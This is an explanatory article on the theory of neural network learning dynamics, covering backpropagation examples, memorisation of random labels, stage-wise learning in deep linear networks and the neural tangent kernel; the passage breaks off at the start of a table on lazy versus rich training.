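# How Training Shapes What a Neural Network Computes: Theories of the Learning Mechanism

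## Weight updates and the decision process they produce

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, such as the label "dog". The weights start at random values. A training procedure then compares the network's outputs with the right answers on a set of examples, shifts every weight slightly, and repeats these two steps many thousands of times. The computation by which the trained network turns an input into an output is its decision process. Usually a great many decision processes would fit the training examples equally well, and researchers who study the learning mechanism try to explain why training arrives at a particular one.

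Most networks consist of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the units below it by weights, adds up the results and a constant (its bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the pattern of activity that an input produces in a hidden layer is the network's representation of that input.

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the training procedure that is still the basis of the field. In one demonstration, small enough to follow completely, the network receives a row of six binary digits and should turn its output on only when the row reads the same in both directions. A network with two hidden units learned to do this after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. In each hidden unit, the weights on mirrored positions had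 become equal in size and opposite in sign, so the inputs from a symmetric row cancel. Both hidden units then stay off, and the output unit's positive bias turns it on. The weights in each half were in the ratio 1:2:4, which gives each of the eight possible half-rows a different sum, so only its mirror image can cancel it. Any other row turns on one of the hidden units, which suppresses the output.

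This fully describes a decision process but does not explain why training produced that process. Weights in the ratio 1:3:9 would have separated the half-rows just as well.

### One step of backpropagation

Training needs a number to lower. The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are; Rumelhart and colleagues used half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step against the gradient, the direction in which the loss falls fastest:

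new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Backpropagation computes the gradient in two passes. The forward pass computes the activity of each layer, from first to last. The backward pass starts from the error at the output and applies the chain rule one layer at a time, using the derivatives it has just computed for the layer after it.

The smallest network with a hidden layer has one input x, one hidden unit and one output. Without nonlinear functions or biases, it computes f = w₂·w₁·x. In this example, x = 1, the target is 1, the initial weights are w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.2, the learning rate is 0.1, and the loss is ½(error)².

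- Forward pass: the hidden unit's activity is 0.1 and the output is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.020. The error is 0.98 and the loss is 0.480.
- Backward pass: the slope of the loss with respect to the output is −0.98. The weight w₂ multiplies a hidden activity of 0.1, so its slope is −0.98 × 0.1 = −0.098. A change in w₁ reaches the output only through w₂, so its slope is −0.98 × 0.2 = −0.196.
- Update: w₁ becomes 0.1 + 0.0196 = 0.1196, and w₂ becomes 0.2 + 0.0098 = 0.2098. The output rises to about 0.025 and the loss falls to 0.475.

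Each weight's update is proportional to the other weight, so while both weights are small, both updates are small, even though the error is near its largest. The output reaches 0.136 after ten steps and 0.536 after twenty. The twentieth step adds about 0.051, ten times as much as the first. Learning starts slowly, speeds up as growth in each weight makes the other's updates larger, and slows again as the error shrinks.

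If both weights started at exactly zero, they would never change, because both slopes would be zero. But raising the two weights together would lower the loss, so this point is a saddle point rather than a minimum. At a saddle point, the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some direction. Training becomes very slow when it passes near one.

Larger networks also have saddle points because their hidden units can duplicate one another. Two hidden units with identical weights receive identical updates and stay identical, which is why Rumelhart and colleagues started from small random weights. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) recounts an analysis by Saad and Solla in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network, and connects the long initial plateau in the student's learning with saddle points at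 which its hidden units all compute similar functions. The plateau ends when the units begin to differ. For networks without nonlinear functions, *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) proves that training from very small weights approaches a first saddle point, and conjectures that it then moves from one saddle point to the next, with a plateau in the training error at each.

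### Gradient flow and real training

Theorists often replace the discrete steps with gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow a differential equation. For the two-weight network it reads

dw₁/dt = (1 − f)·w₂ and dw₂/dt = (1 − f)·w₁

Multiplying the first equation by w₁ and the second by w₂ makes their right-hand sides equal, so the difference w₂² − w₁² never changes. Every pair of weights with w₁·w₂ = 1 fits the target perfectly, and the initial value of this difference determines which pair training reaches. With the same data and loss, a flow that starts at (0.1, 0.2) ends near (0.993, 1.008), while one that starts at (0.1, 2) ends near (0.486, 2.056).

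Gradient flow can be a poor approximation of gradient descent at ordinary learning rates. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) tracked the sharpness of the loss, which is its curvature in the most steeply curved direction. On a bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent overshoots further with every step when the sharpness exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. They trained an image network on part of CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, with η = 0.01. The sharpness reached the threshold of 200 at around step 2,900. The weights began to oscillate and the loss rose, as expected on a bowl-shaped loss, but then the sharpness dropped and the oscillation died down. For the rest of training, the sharpness stayed near the threshold while the loss fell unevenly.

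Oscillation along a sharply curved direction pushes the weights towards flatter regions. Cohen and colleagues included this effect in a corrected differential equation, the central flow, which tracks the averaged path of the oscillating weights. They derived it informally and checked it numerically for training that uses the whole dataset at every step. Results derived for gradient flow may still describe real training well, but they need to be checked.

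Researchers can check how the decision process changes during training. They can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any moment and compare, for example, the process at step 1,000 with the one at step 10,000.

### Networks that fit random labels

The update rule is completely known, and a computer can execute it exactly, but knowing the rule may not be enough to predict which solution training will reach. In the two-weight network, it doesn't matter which one it reaches, because every solution computes f = x. In a larger network, two sets of weights can produce the same outputs on every training example but different outputs on other inputs.

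Statistical learning theory long explained good performance on new data by the limits of the model: a model that fits its training data despite being too restricted to fit noise has probably found a real pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether neural networks are restricted in this way. They replaced every label in the 50,000-image, ten-class CIFAR10 training set with a random one, then trained standard networks with the settings they had used for the true labels. The table gives their results without explicit regularisation, meaning techniques intended to discourage overfitting. The last two rows are plain layered networks, the first with three hidden layers and the second with one.

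| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| 3 × 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| 1 × 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Networks trained on random labels did no better on the test set than guessing among ten classes. They had memorised the training set, and training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. The Inception network also reached zero training error when Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random pixels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without retuning.

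"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" also proves that a network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d weights can memorise any outputs for n examples with d input numbers each. The construction projects the examples onto a line so that no two coincide, which takes d weights, and gives each example a hidden unit that stays at zero until the input passes a threshold just below that example. The first example then activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on, so for any list of targets there are output weights that produce it. A network built this way for CIFAR10 would look up each training image's label without representing what the image shows. At the image size in these experiments, it would need 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table.

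The experiment seriously weakened the older explanation. Rademacher complexity, one of its central measures, is defined by how well a family of functions can fit random labels. These networks fit them almost perfectly, so the measure gives no useful guarantee about performance on new data. The retrospective essay *the paper that killed deep learning theory* argues that the experiment ruled out every complexity measure that depends only on the family of functions and on properties of the algorithm that ignore the data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the remaining puzzle, which is why the learning algorithm generalises well even though the class of models available to it is not simple.

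Regularisation improves test accuracy, but not by enough to save the older account. Image cropping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised the small Inception network's test accuracy on true labels from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, the full set of techniques produced a larger gain, from 59.80% to 77.84%, but 59.80% is already far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. Most of the accuracy therefore came from something other than explicit regularisation. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the training procedure might favour some solutions over others, an effect now known as implicit bias.

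There is a lot of room for such a choice. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that separately trained networks that have memorised the same random labels still differ substantially in their predictions for new images.

### Shared patterns before noise

A network that can memorise noise might also be memorising real data. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) investigated this question in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, a reply to Zhang and colleagues. They ran experiments on CIFAR10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

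Arpit and colleagues found that some examples in real data were much easier for a network to learn than others, which should not happen if it merely stored examples one by one. They trained a network for a single pass through the data from each of 100 random initialisations, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got many examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run. With random inputs, the counts varied far less, and their spread was close to what chance would produce if all examples were equally hard. This suggests that the easy examples in real data share patterns that a network can learn in one pass.

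They then randomised between 20% and 80% of the training labels. Accuracy on held-out images with correct labels peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, and declined as the network went on to fit the random labels. They also measured the share of held-out images for which a change too small for a person to notice could alter the network's predicted class. A high share means that the boundaries between classes are densely packed around the data. The share grew during training, and grew sharply once the network began fitting the random labels.

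Adding examples increased the time needed to reach perfect training accuracy much more for noise than for real data. A new photograph of a truck is partly redundant if the network has already learned what trucks have in common, but the network always has to fit a noise example from scratch.

The two papers' findings on regularisation can both be true, although *Explainable Deep Learning*, a survey by Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), presents them as reaching different conclusions. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, could hinder memorisation of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data. Zhang and colleagues had asked a different question, whether networks still generalise without regularisers. They also report that AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels, which fits Arpit and colleagues' later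 result.

The experiments also separate pattern from noise less cleanly than they first appear to. Real images with random labels still have structure that training can pick up, and Arpit and colleagues saw signs of this in their own counts. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that such training can help a network later learn new images with real labels, though under some conditions it hurts because the later layers have become too specialised. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) cites evidence that probes, small classifiers applied to a network's hidden layers, can generalise better than one would expect from a network that has memorised its labels.

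Arpit and colleagues established an order of events in fairly small networks trained on two image collections, but they did not claim to know its cause. They wrote that because the same networks can fit noise, it remained unclear why training on real data finds solutions that generalise.

### How the research area took shape

Ras and colleagues called this kind of work "learning mechanism" and listed it among the topics bordering on explainable deep learning. They described it as the search for principles behind how a model's parameters change during training, and divided it into two strands. Semantics-related analyses relate learning to concepts people understand, for instance by finding units that respond to particular objects. The other strand covers statistical patterns of convergence, such as which layers settle first, and the memorisation experiments belong to it.

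Research on how networks learn semantic structure dates back to early work on backpropagation. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, such as who Colin's aunt is. The input had a separate unit for each of 24 people and 12 relationships, and didn't indicate nationality or age. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, one hidden unit mainly distinguished English from Italian people, another encoded generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The network also completed the four remaining facts correctly. Because the two trees have the same shape, it could use much of the same representation for both.

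The survey's definition is awkward, though, because most of the semantic studies it lists, like the family-tree analysis, examine a network after training has ended. They explain what the network has come to encode rather than how it learned to encode it.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes that distinction central. It proposes a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of training modelled on the branches of physics that describe motion. The theory starts from the fact that the architecture, data, task and update rule are all explicit, and that researchers can record every weight and gradient during training. Because these ingredients interact in a nonlinear system with an enormous number of variables, Simon and colleagues aim to predict coarse quantities and average behaviour, precisely enough that the predictions could be shown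 wrong. Whether this can grow into a theory of large models is disputed. The retrospective essay's author at first thought the programme had lowered its ambitions too far, but became slightly more positive after reading further.

They contrast it with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into features (properties of the input that a network encodes) and circuits (connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation). They write that this field has mostly described what networks have learned, and has much less often explained why those mechanisms form.

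In the symmetry detector, the cancelling weights explain how the finished network works. Explaining how training produced it would require starting from the random initial weights and the 64 rows and deriving the ratio 1:2:4, or at least showing why training favours it over 1:3:9. For the two-weight network, this derivation takes a few lines because w₂² − w₁² stays constant during training, so the initial weights determine the final ones. Deep linear networks extend that example to many inputs, outputs and layers. Simon and colleagues count them among the few settings where theorists can often still solve the whole course of learning exactly.

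## The order in which a linear network learns distinctions

A deep linear network is a layered network without biases or nonlinear functions. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and passes on the result. With one hidden layer, the network computes

ŷ = W₂W₁x

where x is the list of input numbers, ŷ is the list of outputs, W₁ holds the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it. The product W₂W₁ is itself a single matrix, so a shallow network, with one layer of weights and no hidden layer, could compute exactly the same function.

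A hidden layer changes how a linear network learns, because the update to each layer depends on the current weights in the other, as in the two-weight network w₂·w₁·x. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the equations of learning for larger linear networks that start from suitable weights. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses the solution to explain how concepts develop.

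### From single examples to independent modes

In the 2018 model, the input identifies an item, such as a canary, and the target outputs y are its properties, such as flying. After each example, gradient descent on the squared error changes the two layers by

ΔW₁ = η·W₂ᵀ(y − ŷ)xᵀ and ΔW₂ = η·(y − ŷ)(W₁x)ᵀ

where ᵀ exchanges a matrix's rows and columns. If the learning rate η is small, the weights barely move during one pass through the P examples, so the changes from that pass simply add up. In the limit of small steps, this gives

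τ·dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σʸˣ − W₂W₁Σˣ)

τ·dW₂/dt = (Σʸˣ − W₂W₁Σˣ)W₁ᵀ

Time t counts passes through the data, and τ = 1/(Pη). The examples affect learning only through two tables of averages. Σˣ, the average of xxᵀ, contains the correlations among the inputs, and Σʸˣ, the average of yxᵀ, contains the correlations between inputs and properties.

Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong. Σˣ is then the identity matrix and drops out, which leaves Σʸˣ to drive all the learning. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum of simple patterns:

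Σʸˣ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a mode. Its vector v gives a weight to every item, its vector u gives a weight to every property, and its singular value s is the strength of the association between v and u. The v vectors are at right angles to one another, and so are the u vectors.

Suppose that at the start of training each mode passes through its own direction in the hidden layer, without mixing with the others. Then two numbers describe each mode: c, its strength from the input to the hidden layer, and d, its strength from the hidden layer to the output. The matrix equations reduce to

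τ·dc/dt = d(s − cd) and τ·dd/dt = c(s − cd)

These are the equations of the two-weight network, with s as the target. A linear network that starts this way behaves like a collection of two-weight networks that learn side by side. Small random weights meet the condition only roughly, but the mixing between modes decays during training. They also make c and d roughly equal. Setting c = d, the overall strength a = cd obeys

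τ·da/dt = 2a(s − a)

so a mode grows in proportion to what the network has already learned of it and to what remains. From a starting strength a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from a₀ to s. Rising from a small strength ε to within ε of s takes about (τ/s)·ln(s/ε). The logarithm changes little from mode to mode, so a mode twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn.

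### Four living things and seven properties

Saxe and colleagues illustrate the theory with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow. The canary and the salmon move, while the oak and the rose have roots. Each also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

Each item has its own input unit, which takes the value 2 for that item and 0 for the others. The average of xxᵀ over the four items is then the identity matrix, as the theory requires, and Σʸˣ is half the table of properties.

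The singular values of Σʸˣ follow from the number of properties that items share. Each item has three properties. It shares two of them with the other member of its kingdom and one with each member of the other kingdom. The matrix of these counts has the eigenvalues 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 for the pattern that treats all items alike, 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 for animals against plants, and 3 − 2 = 1 for the contrast between the two members of each kingdom. The singular values are half the square roots of these eigenvalues. The last two columns of the table below give the time each mode takes to grow from a strength of 0.001 to half its final strength.

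| Mode | Weights on canary, salmon, oak, rose | Strength s | Half-rise, with hidden layer | Half-rise, shallow network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living thing | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | √7/2 ≈ 1.32 | 2.72τ | 0.69τ |
| Animal or plant | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | √3/2 ≈ 0.87 | 3.90τ | 0.69τ |
| Canary or salmon | 0.71, −0.71, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 6.21τ | 0.69τ |
| Oak or rose | 0, 0, 0.71, −0.71 | 1/2 | 6.21τ | 0.69τ |

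The names of the modes are interpretations, but the network's predictions support them. When the network has learned only the "living thing" mode, it predicts the average of the four items for every item: 1 for growing, 0.5 for moving and for having roots, and 0.25 for each of the other four properties. Learning the "animal or plant" mode changes the prediction to the average for the item's kingdom, so the canary and the salmon both get 1 for moving, 0 for roots, and 0.5 for flying and for swimming. The last two modes distinguish the two items within each kingdom. These modes are equally strong, so the decomposition could also mix them in other ways, but the predictions would be the same because the modes grow together.

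In this example the modes determine the order of learning, and every network with enough hidden units ends with the same function. With a narrower hidden layer, the strengths of the modes also affect the final function. A network with two hidden units can hold only two modes, and the 2013 analysis shows that the only stable end point keeps the strongest two, while every other combination is a saddle point. After training, this network would predict 0.5 for flying for both the canary and the salmon.

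The shallow network has no such order. Its single matrix obeys τ·dW/dt = Σʸˣ − W, so each mode follows

b(t) = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)) + b₀·e^(−t/τ)

where b₀ is its starting strength. Every mode closes the same fraction of its remaining gap in the same time, and all four reach half strength at about 0.69τ. The data contain the same hierarchy in both cases, but only the network with a hidden layer learns it in stages.

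One equation covers both cases and deeper networks as well. For L layers of weights that start with equal strength in a mode,

τ·da/dt = L·a^(2 − 2/L)·(s − a)

With L = 1, growth does not depend on a, and the mode approaches its target exponentially. With L = 2, the equation is the sigmoid one, and with more layers growth depends even more steeply on a. But depth need not make training much slower. When Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks of up to 100 layers on handwritten digits, starting from separated modes and choosing the best learning rate for each depth, the number of steps needed to learn the task levelled off as the networks got deeper.

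### Categories, false predictions and typical members

Saxe and colleagues generated data from a branching tree to show that broad distinctions come first in more than one small example. Each property starts at the root with a random value of +1 or −1 and has a small chance of flipping along each branch. The items sit at the tips, so items with a more recent common ancestor share more properties. With many properties, the modes follow the splits in the tree, and broader splits have larger singular values. A linear network that starts from small weights therefore learns the broader distinctions first. If every branch divides into the same number of new branches, the learning time grows exponentially with the depth of the split.

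However, the network learns the strongest distinctions first, and these are not always the broadest. If the canary in the four-item example had ten properties of its own instead of one, the strongest mode would mostly concern the canary, with an item weight of about 0.95, against 0.23 for the salmon and 0.15 for each plant. Saxe and colleagues also constructed hierarchies in which categories at a middle or low level are so unlike each other that their similarity is negative, and those levels can then have the larger singular values. They suggest this may be one reason people name a thing as a bird faster than as an animal or a robin.

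The theory also accounts for long periods of little progress followed by sudden improvement. Lowering the starting strength from 0.001 to 0.000001 delays the time at which the "living thing" mode reaches half of its full strength from 2.72τ to 5.33τ, but its climb from 10% to 90% of full strength still takes 1.66τ. As the starting strength approaches zero, so does the climb's share of the training time. Psychologists have reported similar stage-like changes in children.

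Learning in stages can also produce errors that appear in none of the training examples. In the four-item network, the prediction that a salmon flies is the sum of three contributions, whose final values are 0.25 from "living thing", 0.25 from "animal or plant" and −0.5 from "canary or salmon". The network learns the positive contributions first, so the prediction climbs to about 0.36 at 4.7τ, then returns to zero as the network separates the two animals. Earlier, the network also wrongly predicts that the oak moves, but this error is smaller, with a peak of about 0.28.

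Saxe and colleagues call these errors illusory correlations and compare them with children's false beliefs, such as the idea that worms have bones. Gradient descent lowers the total error over all items and properties, and the quickest way to do so can temporarily raise the error on one fact. In a shallow network, every prediction moves steadily towards its final value, so these errors never occur.

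The same stages affect how the network extends a new fact about one item to others. Suppose it learns that the canary has a new property, and only the weights from the hidden layer to that property's output change. The prediction for another item then depends on how closely that item's hidden representation resembles the canary's. If the network has learned only the "living thing" mode, it extends the property fully to all four items. After it learns the "animal or plant" mode, the prediction is still 1 for the salmon but about 0.21 for each plant. At the end of training, it is 0.37 for the salmon and 0.14 for the plants. Children's generalisations also tend to narrow with age.

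People judge a sparrow a more typical bird than a penguin, and they answer questions about typical members faster. In this theory, an item's weight in a mode's v vector measures how typical the item is of that distinction, and a larger weight produces a larger response at the output. Earlier definitions of typicality were often circular, because finding the members of a category required knowing which properties matter, and finding those properties required knowing the members. In the singular value decomposition, each item's weight is a weighted sum of its properties, and each property's weight is a weighted average over the items. The network learns both sets of weights at the same time.

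Saxe and colleagues also worked out when a category is coherent enough to learn at all. They considered K₀ items that tend to share K₁ properties, hidden in a larger table of N₀ items and N₁ properties. A property occurs with probability p inside the category and with a lower probability q elsewhere. Learning depends on a single number:

C = (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) · K₀K₁/√(N₀N₁)

The network does not learn the category if C is 1 or below, and above 1 it learns it better as C grows. In a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with the first factor equal to 1, the network learns a category of 40 items and 40 properties (C ≈ 1.26) but not one of 35 items and 35 properties (C ≈ 0.97).

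These results match the general pattern of findings about human concepts. Saxe and colleagues did not fit the model to measurements of individual children, and they listed phenomena that they thought needed nonlinear processing, including dementia as simulated by damaging a network. *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia* (2025) found that a linear network can reproduce at least one pattern of semantic dementia, the loss of specific knowledge before general knowledge. Deleting hidden units from a trained network damaged all levels of the hierarchy at once, but when the network kept learning after the damage, it lost the specific properties first.

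### Comparison with nonlinear networks

Saxe and colleagues developed their theory to explain a simulation from Rogers and McClelland's book *Semantic Cognition* (2004), in which a nonlinear multilayer network learned the properties of plants and animals. The network's hidden representations first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. Saxe and colleagues calculated the paths that these representations would take in a linear network and plotted them in two dimensions beside those from the simulation. Both plots branch in the same order.

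This comparison is only qualitative, because the calculation used data from the branching tree rather than the original training set. In a closer test in the 2013 paper, Saxe and colleagues trained a linear and a nonlinear network on the same task, with 32 uncorrelated inputs and 1,000 properties generated from a five-level tree. The nonlinear network's hidden units used tanh, a function that is almost linear for small inputs and flattens for large ones. In both networks, the modes rose in the predicted order and at roughly the predicted times, with some delay from competition between modes and from the flattening.

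Saxe and colleagues warned that the close match probably depends on the task. Small initial weights keep tanh units in their nearly linear range, so the theory should work best early in training and may fail later.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, also learned broad distinctions such as animals against plants before finer ones when trained on natural language. The paper explains this mathematically with a simplified model in which the scores for possible next words are the product of two trained matrices, so a mode's learning time is again proportional to 1/s. The transformer's behaviour fits this explanation, but the derivation does not cover the whole transformer.

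### The balance between layers

The two-weight network conserves w₂² − w₁² under gradient flow. In a deep linear network, each separate mode likewise conserves d² − c², and a matrix version holds for whole layers. Write E for the remaining error term, Σʸˣ − W₂W₁Σˣ. The update equations make W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ change at exactly the same rate, (W₂ᵀEW₁ᵀ + W₁EᵀW₂)/τ. Their difference therefore stays constant:

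W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = constant

The derivation works for correlated inputs too, and in deeper linear networks the same law links each pair of successive layers.

The conservation law comes from a symmetry. Doubling c and halving d leaves the output unchanged, so the loss is flat along that direction and gradient flow never moves along it. Noether's theorem, a result from physics, connects symmetries of this kind with conserved quantities. The law also justifies setting c = d when deriving the sigmoid, because if both start near zero, their squares differ very little, and that difference stays fixed while both grow.

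Layers that start far out of balance learn differently. Writing λ for d² − c², the strength of a mode obeys

τ·da/dt = √(λ² + 4a²)·(s − a)

With λ = 0, this is the sigmoid equation. If λ is very large, the square root hardly changes during training, and every mode approaches its target exponentially at the same rate, as in a shallow network. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) proved in *From Lazy to Rich* that this transition occurs, and solved the full matrix equations for two-layer networks in which W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ equals λ times the identity matrix. A standard random initialisation approaches this condition in very wide networks. Whether a network with a hidden layer learns strong modes first therefore depends on its starting weights.

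Real training takes finite steps, which break the conservation law slightly. For the two-weight network with x = 1, one step of gradient descent multiplies w₂² − w₁² by 1 − η²e², where e is the error. With initial weights of 0.1 and 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step reduces the difference from 0.03 to about 0.0297. This drift normally fades as the error approaches zero.

Random noise in the targets keeps the error from disappearing, so the drift accumulates. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, studied this effect in a wide network where the weights into each hidden unit start much larger than that unit's output weight. They proved that the noise gradually shrinks the first layer's weights and moves training out of the regime in which the weights barely change. The effect is of order η², so it does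 not appear under gradient flow.

### Assumptions and later exact solutions

The sigmoid solution needs a learning rate well below 1/(s₁P), where s₁ is the largest singular value. It also needs small, balanced starting weights, modes that do not mix, uncorrelated inputs and a linear network. Later work has relaxed several of these conditions, usually one or two at a time.

Fixed modes are a special case. As *Compressive Sensing* (2026) points out, the singular vectors of a linear network's weight product generally change during training along with the singular values. The network can therefore change which items and properties it groups together as well as how strongly it associates them. An alternative solution, which *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) traces back to Fukumizu in 1998, requires balanced layers but does not require the starting weights to match the data's modes.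 Braun and colleagues revised it in 2022, and Dominé and colleagues extended it to unequal layers, though they still assume uncorrelated inputs.

*Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (2025) proves that, under a relaxed balance condition, one can describe how a network's overall function changes during training using only that function and the initial weights, without following every layer. The result holds for networks of any depth with square weight matrices.

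Simon and colleagues report that many analyses of linear networks consistently find that the networks learn strong components first. Greater depth, smaller initial weights, more noise from small batches of examples and an explicit penalty on large weights all strengthen this tendency. Networks with nonlinear functions are harder to analyze. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) studies networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, by calculating the dynamics of linear networks and of modules built from them.

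Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, allow a restricted form of correlation among the inputs. They ask when a network learns to represent a concept as the same direction in different contexts. Their example has two shapes and two colours. Subtracting the representation of a red circle from that of a red square gives one direction for shape, and doing the same with the blue shapes gives another. The cosine of the angle between these directions is 1 if they point the same way.

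Two modes determine this cosine: the shape mode and an interaction mode, which separates red squares and blue circles from the other two combinations. The growth rate of each mode is proportional to the product of its strength in the inputs and its strength in the targets. If νx and νy are the ratios of interaction strength to shape strength in the inputs and the targets, the cosine at the end of training is

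(1 − √(νx·νy)) / (1 + √(νx·νy))

The final cosine is 1/3 when the modes are equally strong in the inputs (νx = 1) and the interaction is a quarter as strong as shape in the targets (νy = 1/4). The cosine is 1 if the interaction is absent from either the inputs or the targets.

How the network reaches this value again depends on the order in which the modes grow. When shape has the larger product of strengths and the initial weights are small, the shape mode grows first, and the two directions become almost parallel. The interaction mode grows later and increases the angle between them. The smaller the initial weights, the longer the directions stay nearly parallel, so a network can appear to have settled on a shared direction for shape long before training has finished.

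The exact solution assumes a highly symmetric dataset and an output layer that adjusts almost instantly to the hidden layer. Yang and colleagues tested some of its predictions by training small convolutional networks, which violate these assumptions, on images of coloured shapes. As predicted, larger initial weights lowered the maximum cosine reached during training, and deeper networks ended with higher cosines.

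In a linear network, targets without an interaction mode always lead to parallel directions. Yang and colleagues extended the theory to ReLU networks, where this holds, under further symmetry assumptions, only if the interaction is no stronger than shape in the inputs. They also proved that, in very wide two-layer networks, applying either ReLU or a sigmoid-like function never makes the directions more parallel and generally makes them less so. When they removed the nonlinear function from one block of Gemma 4 E2B, a Google language model, the directions became more parallel in all 18 sets of translated word pairs they tested. The model was already trained, so this result supports the prediction about nonlinear functions but does not test the predicted course of learning.

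## When training changes the hidden features

A linear network whose layers start far out of balance learns every mode at about the same rate, as if it had no hidden layer. Nonlinear networks have a similar regime, in which they fit their training data while the activity in their hidden layers barely changes from its random initial state. Training then only changes how the network combines the features it started with. Whether this happens depends largely on the scale of the initial weights and outputs.

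### Linearising in the weights

Write θ for the list of all the weights and f(x; θ) for the network's output. If θ₀ is the initial list and ∇f contains the slopes of the output with respect to each weight, the linearised network is

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

It is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of x, because the slopes depend on x. Deep linear networks, by contrast, are linear in x and nonlinear in the weights.

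Under gradient flow on the squared error, each training example xᵢ pushes the weights along its own slopes ∇f(xᵢ), in proportion to its error yᵢ − f(xᵢ). The push also changes the output for any other input x, by an amount that depends on how similar the two lists of slopes are:

df(x)/dt = Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)·(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)), where Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel. If its value for two photographs is large, raising the network's score for "dog" on one also raises it on the other.

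This equation is exact, even for networks whose features change. But as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, it is difficult to use because the kernel changes too. The kernel's rate of change depends on the network's second derivatives, whose rate of change depends on the third derivatives, and so on without end.

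Linearising removes the problem because the slopes, and therefore the kernel, stay fixed. If Θ(X, X) is the table of kernel values for all pairs of training examples, the errors along each of its eigenvectors shrink exponentially, at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. When the table is invertible, training ends at

f(x) = f(x; θ₀) + Θ(x, X)·Θ(X, X)⁻¹·(y − f(X; θ₀))

This is kernel regression, a standard method much older than the neural tangent kernel. The prediction for a new input is the initial output plus a weighted sum of the corrections needed on the training examples, and the kernel determines the weights.

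When very wide networks start from standard random weights, their weights stay close to those initial values throughout training, so the kernel is nearly constant. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026) summarises this result.

Simon and colleagues report that the linearised theory can accurately predict a linearised network's expected error on new data for any target, if it accounts for the structure of the inputs. The theory also shows how the architecture affects which functions a network learns easily. They cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) is close to linear in the weights.

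But the theory tends to overestimate how much data ordinary networks need, and it leaves out changes in the hidden layers. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that if the network enters the equations only through a fixed kernel, nothing that happens inside the network during training affects the outcome.

### Lazy and rich training

The two-weight network w₂·w₁·x shows when linearising is safe. With x = 1 and both weights equal to w, the output is f = w². The slopes of the output with respect to w₁ and w₂ are w₂ and w₁, so the kernel is w₁² + w₂² = 2w², which is twice the output. The table compares two starting points. In both cases, the output has to rise by about 1.

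| | Output from 100 to 101 | Output from 0.01 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
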